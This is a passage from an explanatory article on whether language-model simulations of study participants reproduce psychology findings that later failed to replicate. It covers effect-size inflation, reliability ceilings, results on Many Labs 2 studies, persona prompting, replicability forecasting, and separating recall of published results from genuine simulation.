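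The 76% also needs adjusting because it includes original null results, whereas the formula covers only positive findings. The personas reproduced 74% of the 102 findings that were significant in people, including interactions, which lowers the minimum to 47% at q = 0.5 and 12% at q = 0.7. Sampling error matters too, since with 111 main effects the 95% interval around 76% runs from about 67% to 83%. At the lower end, the minimum would be 34% if half of the findings replicated and zero if 70% did.

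Replications can also be wrong, so a false reproduction may not be a mistake. If 60 of 100 findings are real and each replication has 80% power, the replications will confirm 48 of the real effects and, by chance, about one of the 40 that are not real. The other 51 findings will fail to replicate, but 12 of them are real. A perfect simulator would reproduce those 12, so its false reproduction rate would be 24% even though it made no errors about people. At 65% power, which is roughly what a replication of SCORE's median size has for a correlation of 0.10, the rate would be 35%.

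A high minimum is therefore good evidence that a model reproduces findings that failed to replicate, but weaker evidence that it misrepresents people. It also doesn't show why the model reproduces those findings. The model might have learned the published results, or it might respond to almost any change in wording.

### Published effect sizes that are too large

Comparing effect sizes avoids a yes-or-no verdict, but the original effect may be inflated. Suppose a finding has SCORE's median correlations, 0.25 in the original study and 0.10 in the replication. A model that gives r = 0.25 matches the original study exactly, but its effect is 2.5 times too large if the replication is right. A model that gives r = 0.10 matches the replication but would appear to miss 60% of the original effect.

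Low power and a preference for significant results cause much of this inflation. In *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis*, Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues (2019) calculate its size for a study with two groups of 33 people and a true effect of d = 0.20. The study has 13% power, and its significant estimates average 3.11 times the true effect. About 2% of them have the wrong sign. With a true effect of 0.35 and 48 people per group, power rises to 40% and the significant estimates fall to an average of 1.58 times the true effect.

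Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that it always gets worse as power falls, provided the estimates are unbiased and normally distributed before anyone selects the significant ones. Both power and exaggeration depend only on the ratio of the true effect to its standard error, which they call the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

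power = Φ(SNR − 1.96) + 1 − Φ(SNR + 1.96)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The next table, calculated from their formulas, compares an exactly accurate model with the average significant result.

| Power of the original study | Average significant estimate, relative to the truth | Apparent size of an accurate model's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 3.0 times | 33% of the published effect |
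| 30% | 1.8 times | 55% |
| 50% | 1.4 times | 71% |
| 80% | 1.1 times | 89% |

A study with 206 participants, the median for SCORE's original studies, has about 30% power to detect a correlation of 0.10. The estimates that reach significance would average about 0.18. For a study like this, low power and selection for significant results would account for roughly half the gap between 0.10 and 0.25. Flexible analysis could explain some of the rest, and some of the published effects may not exist.

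Inflation varies with statistical power, so dividing every published effect by the same number would not correct it. A benchmark that mixes small and large studies exaggerates some effects threefold and others hardly at all. If researchers adjust their prompts or fine-tune a model until its effects match the published ones, they make it exaggerate most where the human evidence is weakest.

Inflated human results also make a model's overestimates look smaller than they are. Hullman and colleagues report that in two large comparisons, models produced bigger effects on average than the human studies did. One comparison used published experiments from psychology and management, whose effects are probably already inflated. If a model's effect is 1.5 times the published one, and the published one is twice the true one, the model's effect is three times the true one.

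A researcher who tests a model by checking whether its effect lies within the original study's 95% confidence interval may reject an accurate model more than 5% of the time. Van Zwet and Cator showed that when power is below 50%, the intervals around significant estimates contain the true value less than 95% of the time. In the example with 33 people per group, they contain it about 78% of the time, so a model with exactly the right effect would fail the test about 22% of the time.

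Their remedy is *shrinkage*, which pulls an estimate towards zero by an amount that depends on its precision:

shrunken estimate = published estimate × τ²/(τ² + se²)

Here, se is the standard error of the estimate and τ is the typical size of true effects in the field. For the study of the manager's organisation chart, the published d was 0.55 and the standard error was about 0.25. If τ is 0.2, the shrunken estimate is 0.21, which is still too high but much closer than the published value to the 0.03 found in the large replication. Shrinkage can improve a benchmark's answer key when no replication exists, although the result depends on a reasonable choice of τ.

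### The human ceiling on correlations

Many researchers correlate a model's effects with the human effects across a set of studies. Random error in the human estimates lowers this correlation even when the model is perfect, which statisticians call *attenuation*. The *reliability* of a set of estimates is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between effects:

reliability = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of errors)

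If the errors are random, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × model reliability)

A perfect simulator with no random error has a true correlation of 1 and a reliability of 1, so its observed correlation with the human results is the square root of their reliability. This value is the *human ceiling*. If true effects and sampling error each have a standard deviation of 0.2, the human reliability is 0.5 and the ceiling is √0.5, or 0.71. A model that correlates at 0.60 with these results has reached 85% of the ceiling.

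The ceiling also affects comparisons between models and human replications. Two sets of human studies with a reliability of 0.5 would correlate at only 0.5, because both contain error. A model could reach 0.60 because a very large simulated sample removes most of its random error. It would then predict the original results better than a human replication of the same size as the originals, even though it simulated human behaviour imperfectly.

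Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) apply the correction in detail in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated the appropriateness of 150 behaviours, such as arguing at a party. Four models estimated the average rating in each society. For each behaviour, the researchers correlated the estimates with the survey averages across societies.

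To measure the survey's reliability, the researchers split each society's respondents in half and correlated the averages of the two halves. A half-sample is noisier than the full one, so they adjusted the correlation r with the *Spearman–Brown formula*, 2r/(1 + r). If the halves correlate at 0.68, for example, the full sample's reliability is 0.81 and the ceiling is 0.90. The average ceiling in the study was also 0.90, so about a fifth of the differences in the survey averages came from sampling noise.

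The models' average correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.33 before correction and from 0.26 to 0.40 afterwards, so noise in the survey was not the main reason for their poor performance. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 before correction (0.27 against 0.24) but very slightly lower afterwards (0.32 against 0.33). GPT-5.4's answers varied more from one call to the next, and Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this variation as well as for noise in the survey. The corrected figure estimates how well a model would do if researchers averaged a very large number of calls, so it overstates how well the model would do with only five.

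Noise in human data can also distort how much effects seem to vary. The models' estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey averages did. But sampling error had made the societies look more different than they were, and removing it raised those figures to 47% to 54%.

Researchers can also correct only for human error, as *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) does when comparing correlations between questionnaire scales, on the grounds that models have no equivalent of measurement error in individual people. The paper also warns that underestimating reliability leads to overcorrection. If the observed correlation is 0.60 and the true human reliability is 0.8, the corrected value should be 0.67, but a researcher who wrongly put the reliability at 0.5 would report 0.85.

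The formula also assumes that errors are unrelated to the true effects, which is false when a benchmark includes only significant findings. An estimate of a small effect must contain a large error to be significant, but an estimate of a large effect need not, so the ceiling of 0.71 is only approximate for such a benchmark. Leakage can also push a model above the ceiling, because a model that has learned the published numbers can reproduce their errors. An unusually high correlation with noisy results may therefore be a reason to suspect leakage.

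Measures of error have a similar limit. A model that predicts every true effect exactly will still have an average squared error against human estimates equal to the estimates' average squared standard error. Vivalt (2026) subtracts this amount in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* Where standard errors are available, this lowers the best model's error from 0.021 to 0.015.

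### When the original study found no effect

Human results can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a small study may miss a real effect. The study in Altoè and colleagues' example would miss the effect 87% of the time, and a model that correctly showed it would then lose a point.

Some original null results could conceal real effects, so some of the significant results that models produce where people showed none could be correct. Hullman and colleagues cite models producing significant results for as many as 83% of original null findings. Let u be the share of original null results that conceal a real effect. Even if a model with that 83% rate detects every one of those effects, it must show significant effects in at least (0.83 − u)/(1 − u) of the cases where no effect exists.

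The value of u depends on how the hypotheses were chosen and on the studies' statistical power. Suppose half of 100 hypotheses are true and the original studies had only 20% power. They would miss 40 real effects and correctly find nothing for 47.5 of the 50 false hypotheses, so u would be 46%. The model would still have to produce a false effect in at least 69% of the cases where no effect exists. Low power in the human studies is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 83%.

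The same calculation gives a more favorable result for Yeykelis and colleagues' personas, which showed a significant effect in 14 of the 24 cases where the human p value was above .1. If u is 46%, the minimum rate of false effects would be only 23%. Much of the apparent error could then come from the human studies, although 24 findings are too few to be sure.

*Tracing Psychometric Inference* provides separate evidence that models produce relationships where people show none. When two parts of a questionnaire were uncorrelated in human data, models still tended to show a mildly positive correlation between them. This finding does not depend on whether an experiment reached significance, but it concerns the structure of questionnaires, so it is only indirect evidence about experimental effects.

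A null result can count against a model if its confidence interval is narrow. The replication of the phone-name experiment ruled out effects above d = 0.09, so a model that shows a large effect in that experiment is wrong.

### Sample size and spread in simulated data

Even an accurate human null result will seldom match a model's result if the simulated sample is very large. For two groups of n participants, the smallest significant effect is about d = 1.96 × √(2/n), which is 0.12 with 500 simulated participants per group and 0.03 with 10,000. A model is unlikely to respond identically to two different texts, so with enough runs, almost any manipulation will produce a significant difference.

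Halving the standard deviation of answers has the same effect on statistical significance as quadrupling the sample. Suppose a change in wording moves the average rating by 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, a difference of that size becomes significant with about 6,900 participants per group. If a model gives more uniform answers, with a standard deviation of 0.2, then 123 per group are enough. The average shifts by the same amount in both cases, but Cohen's d rises from 0.03 to 0.25.

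Models tend to give more uniform answers than people. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares simulated samples with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, and finds that the simulations always underestimate the variance of opinion. The closest match was for opinions on homosexuality in Singapore, where the models preserved 66% to 70% of the human variance. Even there, the same shift in the average answer would produce a Cohen's d about a fifth larger for the models than for people.

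GPT-3.5 was a more extreme case. Park and colleagues collected about 1,000 runs for each of 14 studies, and in six of them the answers to a central question hardly varied. In another study, students estimated how likely a teacher was to call on them. Human participants thought it slightly more likely if they had not prepared (d = 0.18 in *Many Labs 2*). GPT-3.5 showed an effect in the opposite direction that was about 14 times as large (d = −2.49).

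Statistical significance is a poor test of whether a model has an effect. If a model responds to every manipulation but in a random direction, a large enough sample will make all of its effects significant, and half of them will match the published direction by chance. Its hit rate, false reproduction rate and agreement rate will all be 50%. A perfect simulator will have the same agreement rate if half of the published findings are true.

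Yeykelis and colleagues matched the size of the simulated sample to that of the original. This keeps the simulated sample from growing without limit, but it also gives the simulation the original study's low statistical power. A perfect simulator run with 33 participants per group would reproduce a true effect of d = 0.20 only 13% of the time. With SCORE's median of 206 participants, it would reproduce a true correlation of 0.10 about 30% of the time. High agreement with small studies may therefore mean that the true effects are large, that the model exaggerates them or that its answers vary too little.

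Large simulated samples also give false confidence in estimates of opinion. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) considers a school that uses a model to simulate students' yes-or-no answers. In one illustration, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated answers, but with 18 or more it is so narrow that it misses the true human value.

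### Validation studies that allow for human error

Hullman and colleagues found that few validation studies consider noise or bias in the human results, and they name three that do. They warn that ignoring these problems could strengthen the belief that small human samples give reliable answers.

Cui, Li and Zhou tested models on 156 published experiments and judged the correlation between human and simulated effects against the correlations found in earlier human replications. This standard is more realistic than a perfect correlation of 1, but a model could exceed it, because a replication has its own sampling error, which a large simulated sample largely avoids.

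The other two exceptions are studies that simulated specific people. Joon Sung Park's team built simulations of about 1,000 people from long interviews, and Toubia and colleagues built them for 2,058 people from survey answers. Both teams ran known experiments on the people and their simulations, and reported which effects the people themselves did not show.

Park's team also adjusted for inconsistency in people's answers. Participants retook the survey two weeks later, and the team divided the model's accuracy by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers and the model matches 68%, the adjusted accuracy is 85%, which is the figure the team reported for a major American social survey. The adjusted score can exceed 100%. Suppose a person would answer "yes" to a question 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. Their two answers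 will match 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time, for an adjusted accuracy of 118%.

Running the experiments on the people being simulated gives a better answer key than the published papers do, because an effect that these people do not show no longer counts as the right answer. Researchers need to compare the results effect by effect as well as counting them, because people and their simulations could both reproduce four effects out of five but differ on which one failed.

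## Models tested on effects that replicated and effects that failed

Only effects that failed to replicate can show whether a model follows the published papers or behaves like people, because a model doing either would reproduce the effects that did replicate. At least three teams have tested models on both kinds of effect, all using studies from *Many Labs 2*.

### GPT-3.5 against the originals and the replications

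Park and colleagues preregistered and used GPT-3.5 to rerun 14 of the 28 *Many Labs 2* studies. They left out studies that needed pictures, handwriting or comparisons between countries. In six of the 14, almost every run gave the same answer to a central question, which made the planned analysis impossible. In the other eight, GPT-3.5 reproduced three of the original findings and matched three of the *Many Labs 2* results. *Many Labs 2*, with human participants, had reproduced four of those eight findings.

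The two percentages are equal, but they come from partly different studies. The table gives effect sizes in d where the studies allow it.

| Claim in the original study | Original | *Many Labs 2* | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People think others share their choice about a traffic fine | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.27 | both |
| A costly scarf seems more generous than a cheap coat | 0.69 | 0.78 | 9.25 | both |
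| Calling people "consumers" lowers trust | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.11, not significant | neither |
| Unprepared students expect the teacher to call on them | 0.39 | 0.18 | −2.49 | neither |
| Reading that nature is orderly makes people keener to pursue goals | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.06, not significant | replication |
| People both award and deny custody more often to a parent with extreme traits | 0.35 | −0.13 | 2.11 | original |
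| People prone to disgust see a director's encouragement of gay kissing as more intentional | present | absent | reversed | neither |
| Asking about a relationship first ties it more closely to life satisfaction | present | slightly reversed | absent | neither |

GPT-3.5 reproduced two of the first four effects, which replicated in people, and one of the last four, which did not. Its hit rate was therefore 50% and its false reproduction rate 25%.

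The last four rows are also the only ones in which the original study and the replication disagree. GPT-3.5 matched the original once, the replication once and neither twice, so there is no sign that it follows one more than the other. A model that fails to reproduce a false effect may still behave differently from people. In the kissing study, people showed no effect, while GPT-3.5 showed a sizeable one (d = −0.58) in the opposite direction to the original claim.

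The verdicts also don't reflect how close GPT-3.5's effect sizes were to the human ones. In the study of consumers and trust, GPT-3.5's effect was almost identical to the one in *Many Labs 2*, but Park and colleagues recorded a failure because its 95% interval (−0.01 to 0.23) included zero. They recorded a success in the study of the scarf and the coat, where GPT-3.5's effect was about 12 times the human one.

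### When every run gives the same answer

Park and colleagues use the term "correct answer" when at least 99% of runs agree on a central question, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. They lost six of their 14 studies this way, and five of those six had replicated in people. The loss reduced the share of replicated effects from nine of 14 studies to four of eight. The missing results would therefore mostly have added to what is known about the hit rate, which is how often the model reproduces real effects.

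Some of the uniform answers depended on the order of the options. When Park and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about its politics, it chose the last option, strongly conservative, in 99.6% of runs. When they reversed the list, it chose the new last option, strongly liberal, in 99.3%.

The order of the answer options could even determine whether an effect appeared. In the story of the company chairman, people reliably assign a lot of blame for a harmful side effect and little praise for a helpful one. With the options in their original order, GPT-3.5 gave the maximum blame and, in 99% of runs, the maximum praise, so it did not show the effect. With the options reversed, it gave the maximum blame in 94% of runs and no praise in 96%, which exaggerated the human effect.

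Six of the nine uniform answers that Park and colleagues checked stayed the same after the reversal, by their standard that 90% of runs still agreed. In the trolley dilemma, the answer in every run was that it was wrong to push a man in front of the trolley. This was still the answer in all 982 runs after the researchers gave each one a random age, race, religion and level of education, so simple personas didn't reproduce the variety of human opinion.

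This study's score also depends on its exclusion rules. No run allowed pushing the man, but 36% allowed diverting the trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. People also accept diverting more often than pushing, and a simple comparison of the two percentages would detect this pattern. However, Park and colleagues had preregistered a different statistic, which they could not calculate. Had they counted the trolley dilemma as a success, the hit rate would have been three out of five.

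### Using simulations to flag weak findings

Saynova and colleagues propose using the model to judge human results, rather than the reverse. If simulated participants don't show a published effect, the finding may be weak and may deserve a replication with people. Large replications are expensive, so even a rough guide to which findings need one would be valuable. The proposal assumes only that models have learned stronger associations for real effects than for false ones. It doesn't require simulated answers to have the same distribution as human ones.

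They tested this on the same 14 studies, of which nine had replicated and five had failed. They collected 1,000 responses for each set-up from GPT-4o and three small open models, and ran each model at three or four temperatures. They dropped a study if more than about a fifth of the responses were unusable. They predicted that a finding would replicate if the model's effect was significant and in the original direction.

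They scored these predictions in three ways. *Precision* is the share of the effects reproduced by the model that also replicated in people. *Recall* is the share of the effects replicated in people that the model also reproduced, so it is the same as the hit rate. *F1* combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each cell below gives precision, recall and F1, in that order.

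| Model | Temperature 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75, 0.38, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.57, 0.67 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.36 | not run |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.00, 0.13, 0.22 | 0.75, 0.38, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.67 | 1.00, 0.43, 0.60 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.75, 0.33, 0.46 | 1.00, 0.33, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.38, 0.55 | 1.00, 0.67, 0.80 (5 studies) |
| Mistral 7B | 1.00, 0.22, 0.36 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.67 | 0.83, 0.71, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.67, 0.80 (5 studies) |

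Saynova and colleagues highlight Mistral's F1 of 0.77 and conclude that models show promise for this task. But a rule that calls every study replicable does slightly better. On the 14 studies, its precision is 9/14, or 0.64, and its recall is 1, for an F1 of 0.78. It also scores 0.78 on the 11 studies for which Mistral gave usable answers at a temperature of 1.0. Only the two settings with an F1 of 0.80 beat the rule, and each covers only five studies, on which the rule scores 0.75.

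F1 is a poor measure for this purpose because it doesn't count correct rejections of false effects. Mistral's F1 would still be 0.77 if it had correctly rejected 100 more of them. Precision is also flawed, because a model can score perfectly by reproducing very few effects. At a temperature of 0.1, Mistral reproduced only two effects, both real, so its precision was 1.

Many of the correct rejections at low temperatures came from models that gave the same answer every time. Saynova and colleagues counted such samples as predictions that the finding would not replicate, whatever the study. Mistral at a temperature of 0.1 gave unvarying answers in nine of the 14 studies. The rule therefore scored it as correct on four of the five effects that had failed to replicate in people, and as wrong on five that had replicated.

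Counting hits and false reproductions separately is more informative. The next table does this using the effect sizes and p values in the two papers, at a temperature of 1.0, which Park and colleagues also used. The last column shows how many studies a researcher would sort correctly by calling all of them replicable.

| Model | Replicated effects reproduced | Failed effects reproduced | Sorted correctly | All called replicable |
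|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| GPT-4o | 2 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 11 | 6 of 11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 3 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 of 7 | 1 of 4 | 8 of 11 | 7 of 11 |

The three small models reproduced real effects more often than false ones, as the proposal requires, but GPT-4o did the opposite. Saynova and colleagues note that GPT-4o was slightly worse than the open models at identifying failed findings. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they gave GPT-4o all of a study's questions at once but gave the open models one question at a time, along with the models' earlier answers.

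The differences between these models would matter a great deal to a researcher using one to screen published findings. If half of 100 findings would replicate, a model with Mistral's rates would fail to reproduce about 52, and 72% of those would be false. A model with GPT-4o's rates would fail to reproduce about 53, but only 38% of those would be false, compared with 50% if the researcher chose findings at random.

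Small technical choices also changed whether a model reproduced an effect. In a test of whether unprepared students expect the teacher to call on them, GPT-4o's effect was d = 0.18 at a temperature of 0.5, the same size found in *Many Labs 2*, but −0.17 at a temperature of 1.0. Both results were significant, so changing the temperature was enough to make the model contradict a real human effect. The highlighted score for each model comes from one of its better temperatures, so it probably overstates how well the model would do on new studies.

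Whether an effect counted as a success also depended on sample size. In the study of consumers and trust, Llama and GPT-3.5 both showed an effect of d = 0.11, but only Llama's counts as a success, because Saynova and colleagues' p values imply about 1,000 runs per condition for Llama, while Park and colleagues had roughly half as many for GPT-3.5. Mistral's only false reproduction, in the kissing study, also had a d of 0.11. Ignoring effects below 0.2 would remove it, but would also remove two of Mistral's five hits and the human effect of consumer wording, which was 0.12.

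The effects remaining in the analysis are not a random selection either. Models sometimes refused to answer the question about gay kissing, and high temperatures produced nonsense for others. A method that works only on uncontroversial questions would leave out many of the findings researchers most want to check.

### Do personas help?

If uniform answers are part of the problem, giving each simulated participant a different background might help. Wong and Maier tested this in a pilot on *Many Labs 2*, reported in a 2026 conference abstract, *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*. They compared direct prompting with personas that included demographic details and psychological traits, such as the Big Five personality dimensions. Personas made the average variance of the answers 2.4 times as large.

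They also made the models' results consistent with *Many Labs 2* more often. The counts below are the smallest whole numbers that fit the reported percentages.

| Effects | With personas | Without personas |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37.5% (6 of 16) | 7.7% (1 of 13) |
| Replicated in *Many Labs 2* | 55.6% (5 of 9) | 16.7% (1 of 6) |
| Failed in *Many Labs 2* | 14.3% (1 of 7) | 0% (0 of 7) |

For the effects that replicated, consistency is the same as the hit rate, and personas seem to have raised it. But the two columns cover different numbers of studies, so the difference may be partly due to which studies were included. One more success without personas would have doubled the rate from 17% to 33%.

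For the effects that failed, the meaning of "consistent" is less clear. Wong and Maier conclude that consistency was especially low for these studies, which suggests that they compared the model's results with those from *Many Labs 2*. If so, the model with personas differed from people in six of seven cases. Any of those six could be a false reproduction or a significant effect in the opposite direction to the original. For example, GPT-3.5 matched *Many Labs 2* on only one of the four failed effects it was tested on, but it also reproduced only one of the four original claims. The false reproduction rate in the pilot could be anything from zero to 86%.

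If "consistent" instead means that the model showed the original effect, then 14.3% is the false reproduction rate, and the models did well. The two readings lead to opposite conclusions, and the pilot's short abstract doesn't give enough detail to tell which is right. Wong and Maier plan to extend the test to the operations management experiments that Davis, Flicker and colleagues repeated, which should add more effects that replicated and more that failed.

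Tests of newer models provide more evidence on the hit rate but none on false reproduction. Liu and colleagues chose 12 studies from about 100 candidates and scored ten models on 45 hypotheses, all supported by later human research. Their probability score ranged from 0.36 to 0.59 across the models and persona designs. These scores are similar to the hit rates above, but even a perfect simulator would score below 1 because the human data are uncertain.

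Richer personas also had mixed effects here. Giving Google's Gemini 3 Flash a whole life story instead of no persona raised its score from 0.50 to 0.67 on individual judgement but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.20 on strategic games.

### Forecasting replicability from the paper

People and programs can also predict whether a finding will replicate from information in the original paper, without simulating participants. They can use the sample size, the p value, the design and how surprising the claim is, while a simulated participant is given only the experiment's materials. A program could therefore predict a failure correctly from a weak p value without knowing how people would behave. Accurate forecasts aren't evidence that a model can simulate people, but forecasting is the obvious alternative to Saynova and colleagues' proposal for identifying weak findings.

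Early results were encouraging. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained statistical models on four large replication projects and predicted 70% of outcomes correctly. The models' AUC was 0.77, meaning that a study that replicated would score higher than one that failed 77% of the time (chance would be 50%). AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* was sceptical of similar later work, partly because its writers had found errors in hundreds of papers that used machine learning.

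SCORE's results partly support this scepticism. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three automated systems that came moderately close to the distribution of experts' judgements but "failed to discriminate between replicable and non-replicable claims". By contrast, the Center for Open Science reports that SCORE's two groups of human forecasters were right 76% and 78% of the time on their best measures.

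The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition, scored with the *Brier score*. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the finding replicated and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% for every claim scores 0.25. The figures come from the Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*.

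| Round | Claims | Teams with a best model below 0.25 | Replication rate, top-rated fifth | Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | about 4 points above the bottom fifth | not given separately |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

*Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, when teams had the first round's results to train on. The third round moved from SCORE's claims to health behaviour, where fewer findings replicated, and the forecasts were too confident. The organisers say in the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* that models need to score below 0.20 consistently before automated forecasts become a practical solution.

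Combining people with programs has not yet produced a clear gain either. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) ran *prediction markets*, in which traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a finding replicates. The final price serves as the forecast probability. The artificial traders, which were not language models, each represented a past replication and bought contracts on papers that resembled it in features such as statistics, authors and journal. Chakravorti and colleagues trained them on 402 replications and held out 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. In the hybrid markets, academic researchers traded alongside these programs for 12 hours.

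The hybrid markets had a lower average error than the program-only markets in four of the six fields, although in psychology the two were nearly the same (0.523 and 0.528). Both psychology errors were higher than the 0.5 that a constant forecast of 50% would have produced. People trading alone did better in psychology, with an error of 0.378. When the final prices are converted into yes-or-no forecasts, the hybrid markets were correct on 16 of the 30 claims and the program-only markets on 17.

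The programs predicted that all 30 findings would replicate and were right about 17. Identical predictions can't show which findings are weak, yet their F1 would be 0.72, higher than the best scores that Saynova and colleagues highlight for GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen.

Even expert traders' forecasts leave a lot of uncertainty about which findings will replicate. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes (interval 0.07 to 0.69). They conclude that running a replication is much more informative than a forecast. A simpler method may do as well as the markets. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) calculates a study's *predictive power*, an estimate of its chance of replicating, and finds that these estimates match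 actual replication rates well, while market prices are too optimistic.

Simulation would be worth adding if it caught weak findings that forecasts based on the original statistics miss. It might, because it uses different information. For example, a study could report a low p value even though neither people nor models respond to its materials. But Saynova and colleagues did not compare their models with such a forecast, so their results cannot show whether simulation adds anything.

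### What so few failed effects can show

These experiments show that models sometimes reproduce effects that people do not show. In one of the failed studies, participants choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. The original study found that people are more drawn to the kiss when they have only a 1% chance of getting either prize. *Many Labs 2* tested more than 7,000 people and found a very small effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.08). GPT-4o showed the original effect at all three temperatures (d = 0.16, 0.40 and 0.37). These results do not establish whether it had learned the published finding or favoured the kiss at long odds for some other reason.

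The experiments also count against the idea that models just reproduce published findings. At a temperature of 1.0, GPT-4o showed only two of six effects that had replicated in people, far fewer than a model would show if it had learned to give the published answer to every well-known study. It reversed the scarf-and-coat effect, with a d of −8.69, compared with 9.25 for GPT-3.5.

The rates remain almost unknown. Llama and Qwen each reproduced none of four failed effects, but a model that reproduces half of all failed effects would do that one time in 16, and the 95% interval for their false reproduction rate runs from zero to 60%. GPT-4o reproduced three out of five, which gives an interval of 15% to 95%. Mistral had the highest hit rate, five out of seven, with an interval of 29% to 96%. Even for Mistral, the gap between the hit rate and the false reproduction rate could easily be due to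 chance (p ≈ .24).

Running more models on the same studies does not solve this, because the number of effects stays the same. At a temperature of 1.0, four of the five failed effects appeared in at least one of the five models, but only the kissing effect appeared in two. The models might therefore have ranked differently on another set of failed effects. To distinguish a hit rate of 70% from a false reproduction rate of 25% with 80% power, a researcher would need about 18 replicated effects and 18 failed ones. If the rates were 60% and 40%, the researcher would need about 97 of each. *Many Labs 2* had 13 failures, and only five were among the text-only studies that Saynova and colleagues used.

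## Whether models simulate behaviour or recall known studies

When a model shows an effect that people do not, as GPT-4o did in the film-star study, the published result may or may not be the cause. A model *recalls* a study when leaked text about it shapes the model's answers, and *simulates* participants when its answers follow from broader patterns in how people respond.

### Why leakage matters more when the findings are unreliable

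Leakage can inflate a model's score on any benchmark. Suppose a model recalls 40 of 100 published findings and gives the published result for each. It guesses at the other 60 and gets half right. If all the findings are true, the model scores 70%. That score overstates how well it would do on new studies, where it would score 50%, but the recalled answers still describe people correctly.

Leakage does more harm if only half of the findings are true, because recalling false findings raises a model's score while making it a worse simulation of people. For example, a model tested on 100 findings, half of which are true, might recall 40, including 20 false ones, and behave exactly as people do in the other 60 experiments. It would reproduce all 40 recalled findings and the 30 true ones among the rest, for an agreement rate of 70%. A perfect simulator that recalled nothing would score 50%. The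 extra 20 points come from the 20 false findings that the model recalled. Judged against people's real behaviour, the model would be right 80% of the time and the perfect simulator 100%.

Famous findings probably leak into training data the most, because textbooks, news articles and later papers repeat them. A model that showed strong ego depletion would match an influential review and look human-like, even though the effect almost vanished in large replications.

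### What recall and simulation predict for a failed effect

A model could respond to a failed effect in at least three ways, depending on what it learned in training.

| Source of the answers | Original materials | Same design, new content |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the original study | effect near the published size | weaker effect or none |
| Recall of the failed replication | no effect | unclear, since the new version may not resemble the replication |
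| Simulation of participants | no effect | no effect, if people show none |

Training data often contain both the original finding and the failed replication. A replication report has to state the original claim, and often repeats the materials and numbers. Text written before the replication gives only the original claim, and some later text repeats it without mentioning the failure. Which result shapes a model's answers may depend on the prompt. A model could correctly answer that an effect failed to replicate, yet still show the effect when a researcher prompts it to respond as a participant.

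If an effect failed to replicate, a model given the original materials should show no effect whether it simulates people or recalls the replication, so a null result is weak evidence of simulation. For example, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B showed none of the effects that failed to replicate at a temperature of 1.0, but they could have learned the replication results, because *Many Labs 2* appeared years before either model.

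Researchers can separate simulation from recall by choosing a model whose training ended after the original study but before anyone reported that it failed to replicate, so the model cannot recall the failure. If the model shows no effect but responds to other manipulations as people do, that supports simulation. If it shows the effect, it may be recalling the original study or responding to almost any change in wording. Testing it on a version of the study with new content can help distinguish these two possibilities, because a model that responds to almost any change should show an effect there too.

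### Naming the experiment and changing its content

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) introduces PsyAgentBench, a benchmark designed to separate recall from other causes of human-like answers. Each experiment had twelve versions, covering every combination of framing, content and persona. The prompt either named the experiment, for example as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, or presented it as a routine task. The content was either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure. The model received an agreeable persona, a disagreeable persona or none. Bose ran each version with 20 random seeds and 8 to 12 items.

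The 41,904 trials cover seven experiments, five of which gave usable results. Bose ran the Asch experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, and the other four only on gpt-oss-120B. The table gives that model's results without a persona. The human figures come from earlier research, mostly on well-supported effects.

| Experiment and measure | People | Textbook, not named | Textbook, named | Invented, not named | Invented, named |
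|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asch: conforming answers | 37% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
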